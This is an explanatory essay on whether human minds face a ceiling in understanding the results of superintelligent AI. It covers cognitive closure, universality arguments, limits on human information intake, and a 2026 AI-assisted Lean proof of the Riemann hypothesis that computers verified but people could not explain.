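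Yampolskiy also argues that because nobody has ever scored above 250 on an IQ test, nobody could understand a concept that required such a score. But IQ compares people on tests they take alone and against the clock, so it is unclear what it would mean for a concept to require 250. Another argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which some true mathematical statements have no proof. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. But the theorem applies to a system of axioms no matter who uses it, so an AI working from the same axioms would lack the proof too.

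The argument from Gödel therefore fails one of the tests for cognitive closure set out in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017). The obstacle must lie in the mind, not in the world. For example, no observer of any kind can see past the edge of the visible universe from here, so human ignorance of what lies there is not cognitive closure. The obstacle must also be complete and hold in principle, not just for lack of time or money.

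Yampolskiy's most convincing point is that human short-term memory holds about seven items, while a machine can hold billions. But this doesn't show that any truth is closed to humans in principle, as the argument requires, and Yampolskiy more or less concedes this. He compares people facing a superintelligence to simple machines that can't recognise patterns more powerful machines can, then grants that with infinite time people would belong to the same class as the superintelligence. The barrier he describes is therefore one of time and memory, though in practice it might keep people out just as effectively as a class of unthinkable thoughts would.

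### Having a theory and being able to picture it

Boudry and colleagues argue that the mysterians confuse two kinds of failure. In "representational closure", people can never develop a correct theory of some part of the world. In "imaginative closure", they have the correct theory but cannot grasp it intuitively. McGinn concludes that people can never develop the correct theory of consciousness, but his evidence is largely that the subject bewilders them. Their bewilderment might be a sign that they could not grasp the theory intuitively if they had it, but it is not a sign that they cannot develop it.

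Their simplest test case is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture one the way people picture a cube, but its properties are easy to work out. Two digits, each 0 or 1, give four possible labels, one for each corner of a square. Three digits give the eight corners of a cube, and four give the sixteen corners of a tesseract. An edge joins two corners whose labels differ in exactly one digit, so four edges meet at every corner of a tesseract. Each edge has two ends, so the tesseract has 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

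Quantum mechanics, the physics of very small things, is a harder test. Its predictions are extremely accurate, yet Feynman thought it safe to say that nobody understands it. It is hard to understand partly because it adds up "amplitudes" instead of probabilities. Each route a particle could take has an amplitude, which is in general a complex number but here can be an ordinary positive or negative one. The probability that the particle arrives is the square of the total. Suppose it can reach a detector by two routes, each with an amplitude of ½. With only one route open, it arrives a quarter of the time. With both open, the amplitudes add up to 1 and it always arrives, whereas common sense suggests it would arrive half the time. If one amplitude is −½ instead, they add up to 0 and it never arrives, even though it would arrive a quarter of the time if either route were closed.

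No everyday object behaves like that, and evolution did not prepare anyone for it. But physics students do acquire a feel for the subject. Boudry and colleagues describe how beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while experts often know roughly what to expect before they calculate and notice when a conclusion looks wrong. Analogies help, especially with waves, which can also cancel each other out. They can also build on earlier analogies. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system. People had once found the solar system equally hard to understand, and Isaac Newton had explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a very high mountain. Each comparison is wrong in places, and students drop it when they no longer need it.

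These cases show that people can understand things they cannot picture. Anyone who has followed the count of a tesseract's edges understands the result in the sense that they can explain why there are 32 and extend the method to a five-dimensional cube, which has 80. But the distinction between having a theory and picturing it leaves out a third possibility, which matters more for AI. A machine might one day find an enormous formula that accurately predicts how any drug will act in the body but that nobody can explain or adapt. People would then have a correct representation in Boudry and colleagues' sense, but the glass-ceiling worry would still have come true.

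The history of gravity is a milder case of the same thing. Chomsky recounts that Galileo and his successors found a theory intelligible only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked that way, with parts pushing on other parts. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, with nothing in between to push. Newton himself thought this absurd and looked for an alternative for the rest of his life, but later physicists got used to it. Chomsky sees this as a retreat, in which scientists gave up on making the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories. Boudry and colleagues see such changes as progress, since the ideas that the earth moves and that solid objects are mostly empty space also once seemed bizarre. Albert Einstein's general relativity later did away with action at a distance, which weakens Chomsky's example, because what had seemed a limit of the human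 mind was partly a defect in the theory. Science and engineering carried on in the meantime, whichever description is right.

### Brains with tools and with other people

The limits Pinker lists are limits of the unaided human mind. People cannot keep ten thousand words in short-term memory, but they can write them down. They can also photograph ultraviolet light and use algebra to rotate a four-dimensional object. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a hostile review of a book by McGinn, Dennett (1991) observes that a brain without pencil and paper probably cannot grasp even long division. Boudry and colleagues similarly distinguish "bare" brains from "scaffolded" ones, which have the help of writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and other people. Premise 2 is plainly true of bare brains, but scientists work with scaffolded ones. The argument therefore needs the premise to be true of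 scaffolded brains, which is much harder to show.

Other people may be the most important part of the scaffolding. Probably no single scientist understands everything that went into the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that thousands of collaborators helped detect in 2012. Boudry and colleagues argue that the scientific community understands it collectively, which they call "distributed comprehension", a phrase borrowed from Dennett. On this view, the idea that understanding must fit inside one head is a prejudice that comes from admiring lone geniuses.

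Collective understanding is less reassuring if nobody can explain how the pieces fit together. Many physicists can do that for the Higgs result, relying on colleagues for the details of the magnets or the statistics. But for some other result, a thousand specialists could each understand one part while no one could explain why the parts add up to the conclusion. The group might still use and even extend the result, but its members would be in much the same position as people who know that a computer has checked a proof.

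Deciding which tools count as scaffolding raises a similar difficulty. If an AI counts, then people with scaffolding can trivially "understand" whatever the AI understands, and the claim becomes meaningless. Understanding seems to depend on whether the person can explain the result once the tool has produced it. Climate scientists rely on computers for far more arithmetic than they could ever do themselves, but they can explain why extra carbon dioxide warms the planet. A scientist who could only report a computer's output would not understand the result.

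Boudry and colleagues also distinguish hard limits from soft ones. The mysterians' language suggests a wall, where progress stops. Boudry and colleagues think a swamp is more likely, where each step is harder than the last but none is impossible, because people have always found some way to approach a puzzle from another side or to understand it partly. Max Planck, one of the founders of quantum theory, noticed that every advance in science makes the next one harder. If this view is right, the limit is not cognitive closure, which has to be complete. That may be little comfort, since people could still fall further and further behind a faster AI.

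### The animal analogy

The argument relies heavily on animals, because they are the only real minds that anyone has found to be closed to something. Rats cannot grasp prime numbers, and people might be equally unable to grasp the ideas of a superintelligence. Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees works the same way. Boudry and colleagues suggest that the difference between people and other animals may be like the difference between a computer and an adding machine. An adding machine can only add, while a computer can run any program, so the gap between a computer and a still better device is not like the gap between an adding machine and a computer.

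They add a thought experiment in which alien anthropologists visit the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens report that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized, slow-moving objects in weak gravity. They conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum physics unless their biology changes. The aliens are wrong, since people now teach both subjects with brains that have hardly changed. The story is an effective warning against quick inferences from evolution to closure. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, directly makes the same complaint that philosophers too often conclude that parts of the world are closed to science because biology constrains it. But the aliens' report can only include ideas that people did eventually reach, because nobody could write in any that people will never reach.

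The analogy with adding machines depends on whether language and writing together were a threshold that a species crosses once or one step among many. The case for a single threshold is that language lets people combine old ideas into an unlimited number of new ones and talk about things they cannot perceive, and writing frees them from the limits of memory. Nothing comparable has been found in other animals. But there have clearly been further steps. People spoke for tens of thousands of years before anyone could write, and wrote for thousands more before anyone had algebra, and each invention made new thoughts possible.

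All of those later steps, though, were additions from outside the brain that people could learn to use without any change to the brain itself. A child from 40,000 years ago who grew up in a modern city would presumably learn algebra at school, and a chimpanzee would not. The analogy holds only if there is another step like the one between the chimpanzee and the child, which schooling could not replace. Nobody has shown that such a step exists, though the child's ability to learn algebra would not rule it out.

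Chomsky rejects the idea that open-ended thought must be able to reach everything. Replying to the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that human progress has no bounds, he writes that "infinite is of course not the same as limitless". For example, English has infinitely many sentences, but they don't include any Greek ones. There are also infinitely many integers, but they leave out most of the real numbers. Pinker also uses the integers, noting that adding them together never produces a fraction.

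The logic is sound, because a mind could have endlessly many thoughts and still be unable to have others. The examples are less persuasive. English speakers can learn Greek, and an English grammar book can describe it. Mathematicians constructed the real numbers from the integers. Most real numbers have no individual description, because there are more real numbers than finite descriptions in a language, but this applies to every mind that uses finite descriptions, including any AI. None of these examples is closed to one mind and open to another, which is what premise 3 requires.

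Dennett sees a different flaw in the comparison with animals. A monkey cannot understand what an electron is, but it cannot understand the question either. "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit," he writes, whereas people understand their unanswered questions about consciousness quite well. Dennett therefore asks for an actual creature that clearly understands a question but can never understand the answer. McGinn's Humean mind would qualify, but it is imaginary. McGinn mentions that young children often understand a question without being able to follow the answer, but they can follow it when they are older. McGinn also claims that someone blind from birth cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and that people cannot conceive of a bat's experience of echolocation. Dennett replies that McGinn assumes this without arguing for it. Even if McGinn is right, these people lack an experience,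 and a blind physicist can still master the theory of light.

If, as Dennett points out, a monkey is not puzzled by electrons, then people would not be puzzled by their own most serious blind spots either, because it would never have occurred to anyone to ask the relevant questions. Bafflement about consciousness is therefore poor evidence that the subject is closed to human minds, and subjects that baffle no one may still be closed.

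### The missing example

Nobody could produce an example of a truth that is closed to human minds, because anyone who stated and understood it would show that it was not closed. Critics may still reasonably complain that they have been given no examples. Pinker accepts that the hypothesis is "almost perversely unprovable", although a solution to one of the old puzzles would count against it. A mysterian can at most name a question and predict that people will never answer it.

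Such predictions have a poor record. John Locke believed that people could never have a true science of matter, and even McGinn says that Locke now looks wrong. Naming a question also invites people to work on it. McGinn said the missing concepts would have to belong to a level that was neither conscious experience nor the physical hardware of the brain. That description was clear enough for Dennett to propose a candidate, the software-level concepts that cognitive scientists already used. Philosophers still disagree about whether software could explain consciousness.

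Boudry and colleagues argue that the mysterians should have to show that no possible combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, could bring people any closer to an answer. They add that McGinn cannot know that the mind is unsuited to explaining consciousness unless he already knows a good deal about how consciousness works. This second point is fair, but no one could meet the proposed burden of proof even if closure were real, because no one can survey all future tools. Optimists cannot show that the tools will always be enough, either.

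People know that prime numbers are closed to rats because people understand prime numbers and have watched rats fail to learn them. A more capable AI could be in the same position with respect to people, which may make the missing example of a closed truth easier to find. Suppose the AI kept producing results that people could check and use. Suppose also that other AI systems could learn to explain and extend those results, but no person could, even after years of the best teaching available. This would not be proof, because a better teacher might still succeed, but it would be far stronger evidence than a feeling of confusion about consciousness. It also would not require anybody to state the closed truth.

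### The weakest premise

Hardly anyone disputes that the mind is a finite product of evolution. Some thoughts are closed to a brain working alone, but it is unproved that any are closed to people with tools and colleagues. The claim that another mind could think the thoughts we can't depends on there being such thoughts. The fourth premise, that later science and technology will depend on closed thoughts, is the weakest, because the mysterians offer almost no support for it. Pinker comes close to denying it. He does not think that closure implies an end to science, and he expects decades of progress on the mind and eventually a complete understanding of it, except for puzzles such as whether one person's red is the same as another's. The standard mysteries include consciousness, free will, the self and morality. Philosophers have failed to solve them for more than two thousand years. In that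 time, other people worked out electricity, vaccines and computers without needing the answers.

Consciousness may be an exception. A theory of it would be part of science, and people may need one to decide whether an AI or a copy of a brain has experiences. If McGinn is right, people could never understand such a theory, although they might be able to use a correct one that a machine had found.

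In the rest of science, including physics and mathematics, there may be concepts that no human can acquire. The theory of evolution doesn't rule them out, but nobody has given a reason to think that they are common or that the useful discoveries depend on them. The more immediate danger is that a result can be too long for anyone to follow, even when people understand every idea in it.

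## The argument that human minds have no ceiling in principle

Believers in cognitive closure hold that some ideas are permanently beyond the human mind. Their opponents often argue from the theory of computation that human minds, given enough time and memory, can understand anything that any mind can. This claim is called universality. All general-purpose computers can run the same programs, given enough time and memory, though some run them faster. If minds are like computers in this respect, a superintelligence could think much faster than people, but it could not have any kind of thought that people can't.

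### From universal computers to universal minds

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed list of rules. One such machine adds 1 to a binary number. It starts at the right-hand digit. If it finds a 1, it replaces it with a 0, moves one square left and repeats the check. If it finds a 0 or a blank square, it writes a 1 and stops. Starting with 1011 (eleven), it ends with 1100 (twelve). Turing proved that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other such machine if its tape begins with a description of that machine. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, except that they have limited memory.

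The argument about minds takes four steps:

1. A universal computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write as a program.
2. A person with a pencil, enough paper and enough time can follow the same rules and so do whatever the computer does.
3. Every mind, whether a brain or an AI, works by some process that a program could reproduce.
4. So a person with pencil and paper can carry out whatever happens in any other mind, and no mind can do a kind of thing that people cannot.

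The first step rests on Turing's proof, and on the fact that nobody has found a mechanical procedure that his machines can't carry out. The second is close to how Turing arrived at the idea, because he modelled the machine on a clerk doing sums on squared paper. The third is an assumption for brains but true by definition for today's AI systems, because they are programs. Someone who thinks that brains do something no computer can do therefore still has to accept the third step for AI.

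Supporters of universality in online forums usually say that a superintelligence would think faster, remember more and follow many lines of thought at once, but they regard these as differences of degree. Chimpanzees could never launch a rocket, however long they tried, whereas the forum writers cannot think of anything useful a superintelligence could do that human civilisation could not also do before the end of the universe. Some of them accept that a machine with a larger working memory might grasp ideas too big for a human brain. Critics reply that a large enough difference of degree has the same effects as a difference in kind. The forum writers' failure to find an example also proves little, as with cognitive closure.

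### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes the stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be explained. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Podcast), he divides the argument into hardware and software.

The hardware half is the argument from Turing. The brain can run any program, so its limits come down to speed and memory, and people can extend both. People could use any machine that thinks faster than a brain to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch also answers the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that aliens might understand things as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Even if their brains had a special part for this, Deutsch replies, it would still consist of cells exchanging electrical signals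 and chemicals. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job, and a person could have one fitted.

This reply depends on a technology that doesn't exist. It suggests that people could remove a limit by changing themselves. That would defeat the glass-ceiling worry in its full form, but it wouldn't show that people as they are have no such limit.

The software half of the argument is that people differ from other animals because they run a program that creates explanations. A wolf can chase a rabbit through a forest it has never seen and avoid every tree, which Deutsch credits to a very sophisticated program in its genes. But the wolf cannot tell a story about the chase, and Deutsch considers telling stories and creating explanations the same kind of activity. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody could rewire it neuron by neuron. In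 his view, no better type of program than the human one exists. His book compares this with systems for writing numbers. Once people had a notation that could express every whole number, no later notation could express more of them.

The ape example shows a weakness in the hardware half of the argument. If an ape's brain can already run any program, apes are universal in Turing's sense, yet they don't understand prime numbers. Being a universal computer is therefore not enough for understanding, and the argument depends on the claim that humans' ability to explain has no limits. Deutsch argues in his book that anyone who denies this must believe that parts of the world have no explanation, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural. But something could have an explanation that another mind can follow and people can't. A commenter on the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal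 Explainers and AI* adds that people could not notice a thought they can't think, so they have no good way to confirm that they are universal.

### Following instructions without understanding them

Somebody could follow the rules of Turing's adding machine perfectly without knowing that the marks on the tape are numbers. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with the "Chinese room" thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for answering Chinese questions. The answers are good, but the person does not understand them.

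Another commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* applies this to universality. The Ackermann function can be defined in three lines, but its values grow so fast that A(4,2) already has 19,729 digits. With an infinite notebook and infinite time, the commenter could probably calculate A(5,5), but wouldn't understand the result in the sense of being able to explain it or fit it into a wider picture. The commenter also imagines teaching a kindergarten child to carry out every operation in a piece of advanced physics. The child wouldn't know what the operations were for and couldn't work them out again after forgetting them.

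A person who carries out a superintelligence's program by hand in a notebook is more like a computer chip, which does not understand the programs it runs, than like someone thinking on paper. One reply is that the person and the notebook understand the result together. Deutsch quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." But Einstein could look at what he had written, see what mattered and go on thinking about it. The person running the program would also be extremely slow. A modern AI chip does roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a person doing one per second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its work.

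The objection succeeds against the four-step argument, which shows that people could carry out any computation but not that they could understand it. It does not refute Deutsch's claim, which is about explanations. The commenter even accepts that a person whose brain slowly gained better hardware might come to understand anything, though the enhanced person could not explain it to their earlier self.

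### Differences between people

If every healthy mind is universal, the large differences in what people manage to learn need explaining. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel cited a survey in which 21–24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people cannot add up a bank deposit slip. When he asked whether such people could learn quantum computing, Deutsch said yes. Apart from cases such as brain damage, Deutsch attributes the difference to software, meaning everything a person has learned, values and wants. He said an acquaintance would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, whereas his own relatives, forced to emigrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

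Patel replied that identical twins who grow up in different families have similar IQ scores. He gave a correlation of 0.8, about what one would expect from testing the same people on two different days. Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents might unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share, and that this treatment might affect the twins' IQ. This is possible, but Deutsch cannot say what the trait is, and genes that affect the brain are a simpler explanation. Even so, a genetic difference in how fast people learn would not prove that slow learners have a ceiling. Someone who learns at a tenth of the usual speed might still learn the same things, but take ten times as long.

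Whatever the cause, most adults never understand quantum computing, and nobody knows how to teach it to all of them. Deutsch can still call them universal explainers, but then being one guarantees very little about what a person will actually learn, and it doesn't guarantee that the best physicists will understand a superintelligence's physics. If universality instead comes in degrees, and the best physicists have more of it than most people, a machine might have more still.

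### What fits into a lifetime

Universality promises understanding only to people with enough time and memory. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to measure how much of each people have.

Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) review evidence that it holds about three or four items. Yampolskiy's figure of seven goes back to the psychologist George Miller in the 1950s. The right number may depend on what one counts, as the subtitle of *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* suggests. An item can be a "chunk", a group of things a person has learned to treat as one. The letters C, I, A, I, B, M are six items to someone who doesn't know the abbreviations and two to someone who does. In one set of experiments, people who could not silently repeat the words remembered about three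 chunks, whether each was a single word or a pair they had already learned. Familiar triples such as "leather brief case" gave similar results.

Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan explain this by supposing that working memory stores pointers. A pointer is like a card in a library catalogue, which takes up the same space whether the book is long or short. An expert can therefore think about a very large structure while holding only three or four pointers, but only after spending years learning what they point to.

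Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate how many bits of information people take in and use per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A good typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. The result is similar for tasks that need almost no movement. A pack of 52 cards can be in about 2²²⁶ orders, so memorising its order takes in about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder studied the pack for 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second. A champion at memorising random binary digits managed about 5 bits per second. The highest figures in their survey, roughly 30 to 50 bits per second, are for reading, speaking and recognising objects.

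The calculation counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as a measure of how much uncertainty about the outcome a person can remove each second. Which key someone presses counts, for example, but not how hard they press it. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that this leaves out too much, because the unconscious control of movement uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and handles far more information. But Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) quotes Sauerbrei as calling the findings on conscious tasks "airtight". Following a proof is a conscious task, so the objection matters less here than it would for a study of walking.

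At 10 bits per second, someone awake for 16 hours a day takes in 576,000 bits a day, or about 10.5 billion bits (1.3 gigabytes) over 50 years. As English text, that would be about 21,000 books of 100,000 words each, slightly more than one a day. Even at 50 bits per second, the total would be only 6.6 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister make a similar calculation for someone who learns without sleeping for 100 years and get less than 4 gigabytes.

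This limit applies to the information that reaches a person. Most people will understand far less than that, just as a typist can copy a contract without following it. People can also learn without new input, by thinking about what they already know, but thinking seems to be about as slow. In the game of Twenty Questions, a player has a few seconds to think of something. If twenty yes-or-no answers are usually enough to identify it, the player chose from about a million possibilities, which is again a rate of 10 bits per second or less. People also think one step at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

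Extra storage would not help much. Zheng and Meister estimate that the connections between brain cells could hold at most about 50 terabytes, roughly 10,000 times as much information as a person's genes and lifelong experience could supply. People are limited instead by how fast they learn and how many things they can consider at once.

### The burden of knowledge

Scientists were already short of time before AI began to add to what they have to learn. They must learn what is already known before they can build on it, and the amount keeps growing. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this problem the "burden of knowledge". He expects researchers to respond by studying for longer before they make a discovery, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams.

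Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, looked for these responses in American patents from the late twentieth century. The average age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Specialisation, which Jones measured by how rarely inventors switched fields between patents, rose by about 6% per decade, and average team size rose by about 17% per decade. In fields where inventors had more earlier work to learn, they specialised more and formed larger teams, but they were not much older at their first patent. This suggests that people cope with a heavy burden of knowledge mainly by learning a smaller part of the subject.

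In a separate study of Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, Jones found that the average age at which they made their major contributions rose by about six years over the twentieth century. An ageing population explains some of that rise. After allowing for it, Jones found that these people began producing important work about eight years later at the end of the century than at the beginning, and that they did not make up for the late start by being more productive in later life.

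Jones's data fit the idea that there is too much to learn, but they don't prove it. Universities and employers might demand more years of study for other reasons, and a first patent is only a rough sign that someone has mastered a field. The data also describe knowledge produced at human speed. Careers can adjust to an increase of 0.6 years per decade, but they might not be able to adjust to a sudden flood of discoveries from AI.

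### How explanation saves time

The burden would be much heavier if every generation had to learn everything in its original form. Newton and Leibniz needed years to develop calculus, which teenagers now learn at school. Good notation, definitions and textbooks let students learn the same ideas with much less effort.

*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of shortening distinguishes the mathematics people care about from the rest. In its simplest example, writing a million takes a million tally marks but only seven decimal digits. Definitions and theorems work the same way, because a mathematician can refer to a long argument by name.

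They tested the idea on MathLib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean. For each entry, they compared the written length with the full length, which they got by repeatedly replacing terms with their definitions until only the most basic symbols remained. Written length stays about the same however many layers of definitions an entry depends on, but full length roughly doubles with each layer. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, report that the longest proof grows from about 600 lines to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms. The expanded figure counts every repetition separately, so it greatly exaggerates the amount of distinct material, but it does show that people can work with an object they could never read in full.

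Not everything shortens so well. Aksenov and colleagues prove that a small number of new names can shorten long expressions enormously if the order of the symbols doesn't matter, as with tally marks. If the order matters and any sequence is allowed, there are too many possible sequences for a dictionary of moderate size to cover, and even a fairly large one shortens the worst cases only by a constant factor. Aksenov and colleagues conclude that human mathematics is a thin, unusually compressible part of everything provable. But people wrote MathLib and chose what to put in it, so the measurements may mostly reflect what people find manageable. They don't show that an AI's mathematics will be just as easy to shorten.

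### Results with no short explanation

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list itself. There are so few short programs that fewer than one such list in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

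For proofs, this measure can be misleading because it ignores how long the program takes to run. Any theorem with a short statement has a proof with a short description: "List every possible proof in order of length, and stop at the first one that proves this theorem." This fully specifies the proof but doesn't explain it, and following it could take longer than the age of the universe. To understand a proof, people need a short version that they can expand in the time they have.

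Some known results may have no explanation short enough for a person to take in. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied trios of whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. They showed that you can colour every number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no such trio is all one colour, but that you can't do this for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof took up 200 terabytes. Reading it at 10 bits per second would take about 150,000 of the 50-year lifetimes used in the earlier calculation. Mathematicians understand the method, but nobody has explained why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825.

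People may still find a short explanation for a result that seems to have none. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every piece of data, so people usually can't tell whether a short explanation doesn't exist or just hasn't been found. People have already shortened some AI-written proofs, such as the one about Landau–Siegel zeros.

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, proposes that whether a result can be understood depends on who is trying to understand it. In Li's account, every mind has a limit, B, on how complex a single mental step can be, and it understands a result by breaking it into a chain of steps that are each within B. A superintelligence with a much higher limit could grasp a result in one step even though the result can't be broken into steps simple enough for people. Li calls this a "factorization gap". People could then confirm that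 the AI had succeeded and memorise what it did, but would never know why it worked.

The idea of a maximum step size fits the evidence on working memory, but Li derives the limit from physics, and the calculation doesn't support it. Erasing a bit of information must release a small amount of heat, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase only a limited number of bits per second. By Li's formula, a brain at body temperature could process about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. That is more than 10²⁰ times the rate that Zheng and Meister measured, so something other than heat must be limiting people.

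Turing's work also rules out a literal gap, because a computer does everything in steps small enough for a person to follow. But there may be far too many steps, and they may mean nothing to the person following them. Li's proposal is more convincing if understanding requires steps that are small enough to hold in working memory and few enough to follow in a lifetime.

AI systems have limits of this kind too. Barkeshli and colleagues note that even a machine a billion times faster than people could not deal with a proof of 10¹⁰⁰ steps, so it would also have to look for mathematics that can be greatly shortened. They suggest that the time needed to find a useful new concept grows exponentially with its size. If every extra part doubles the search, a machine with a billion times more computing power could find concepts with only about 30 more parts in the same time. The formula is a guess,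 but it shows how a huge lead in speed could produce a much smaller lead in the size of concepts. Thirty extra parts would still be a lot for someone who can hold four things in mind, unless the concept divided into smaller ones that people could learn separately.

### A condition for keeping up

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, puts these limits together. People keep up if

N / C ≤ L

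Here N is the amount of important new knowledge that appears each year, C is the factor by which good explanations can shorten it, and L is the amount a person can learn in a year. Nobody has measured N or C. At 10 bits per second, L is at most about 26 megabytes.

Suppose AI systems produce one terabyte of important results in some field each year. To keep up, a person would need explanations about 38,000 times shorter than the originals. If the output doubled every year, after ten years the explanations would have to be about 39 million times shorter.

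C can be enormous, as the MathLib figures show, but only for readers who already know the definitions, and learning those takes time too. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a way to calculate whether defining a new concept shortens a text overall. Suppose a pattern of 50 symbols occurs 100 times, taking up 5,000 symbols. If it is given a one-symbol name, the definition takes 50 symbols and the 100 uses take another 100, a saving of 4,850. If the pattern occurs only once, naming it makes the text one symbol longer. So people could learn thousands of AI results quite quickly if the results all used the same few new ideas, but not if each result needed new ideas of its own.

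People can also divide the work, which multiplies L by the number of people, although somebody still has to understand how the parts fit together. And they can ignore most of what a machine produces. Barkeshli and colleagues give the example of a machine that keeps joining true statements with "and", which creates a vast number of theorems that nobody needs to read. An AI that is good at finding proofs may also be good at explaining them, in which case C would rise along with N. Finding out whether AI systems explain as well as they discover will take experiments, because the theory of computation can't settle it.

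If these measures are not enough, people can fall behind even if they are able to understand everything the AI produces. Suppose AI produces twice as much each year as people can learn, even after good explanations have shortened it, and people have to learn the results in order because later ones build on earlier ones. They would finish the results of year 10 in year 20, and the results of year 100 in year 200. They would eventually learn every result, as universality implies, but the delay would keep growing. If the AI's output instead started at the amount people can learn in a year and doubled every year, they would finish the results of year 10 in year 1,023. People would be able to understand all of those results, but nobody alive when the AI found them would live long enough to learn them all.

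## AI proofs of 2026 that were checked before anyone understood them

Mathematics is the first field with major AI results that people could confirm but not explain. The clearest example is the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician and an AI model proved in November 2026. Computers verified the proof within a day, but nobody could read it. Other AI proofs from that year were much easier to follow, so AI authorship alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

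### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it states that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number never grows much faster than that number's square root, which is the best possible bound. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high, while the square root of a million is 1,000.

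Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador recalls an October 2026 podcast on which Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said that the problem was still beyond AI. Tao thought that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. In March he had said that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. There had been one sign of progress. According to a lecture announcement by the mathematician Youness Lamzouri, an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude had shown that more than 67.25% of the zeros lie on the line where the hypothesis places all of them.

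On 20 November, five weeks after the podcast, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis and a generalised version for a wider family of functions. He published a four-page note but no paper. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof itself consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, totalling about 17 million lines.

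A written version of the proof ran to about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge guessed that most of them were unnecessary. He had first said it was more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he admitted that this was a joke and that he had made the proof long on purpose (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He had guided Claude for months, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

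### What the computer checks established

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out what people should ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists his four questions:

- Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the theorem that mathematicians care about?
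- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that statement as given?
- Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the program that checks each step?

By the end of the next day, several people had answered all four. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, compiled all 175,187 files and ran them through the kernel again. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in an extra assumption. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on and found no errors. A bug could therefore have let a false proof through only if both programs shared it. The Lean and Mathlib communities also confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

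Only Buzzard's first question needs a mathematician's judgement, and it concerns one short statement rather than 17 million lines. People could therefore settle the matter quickly without following the argument, but they learned almost nothing about why the result holds. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said.

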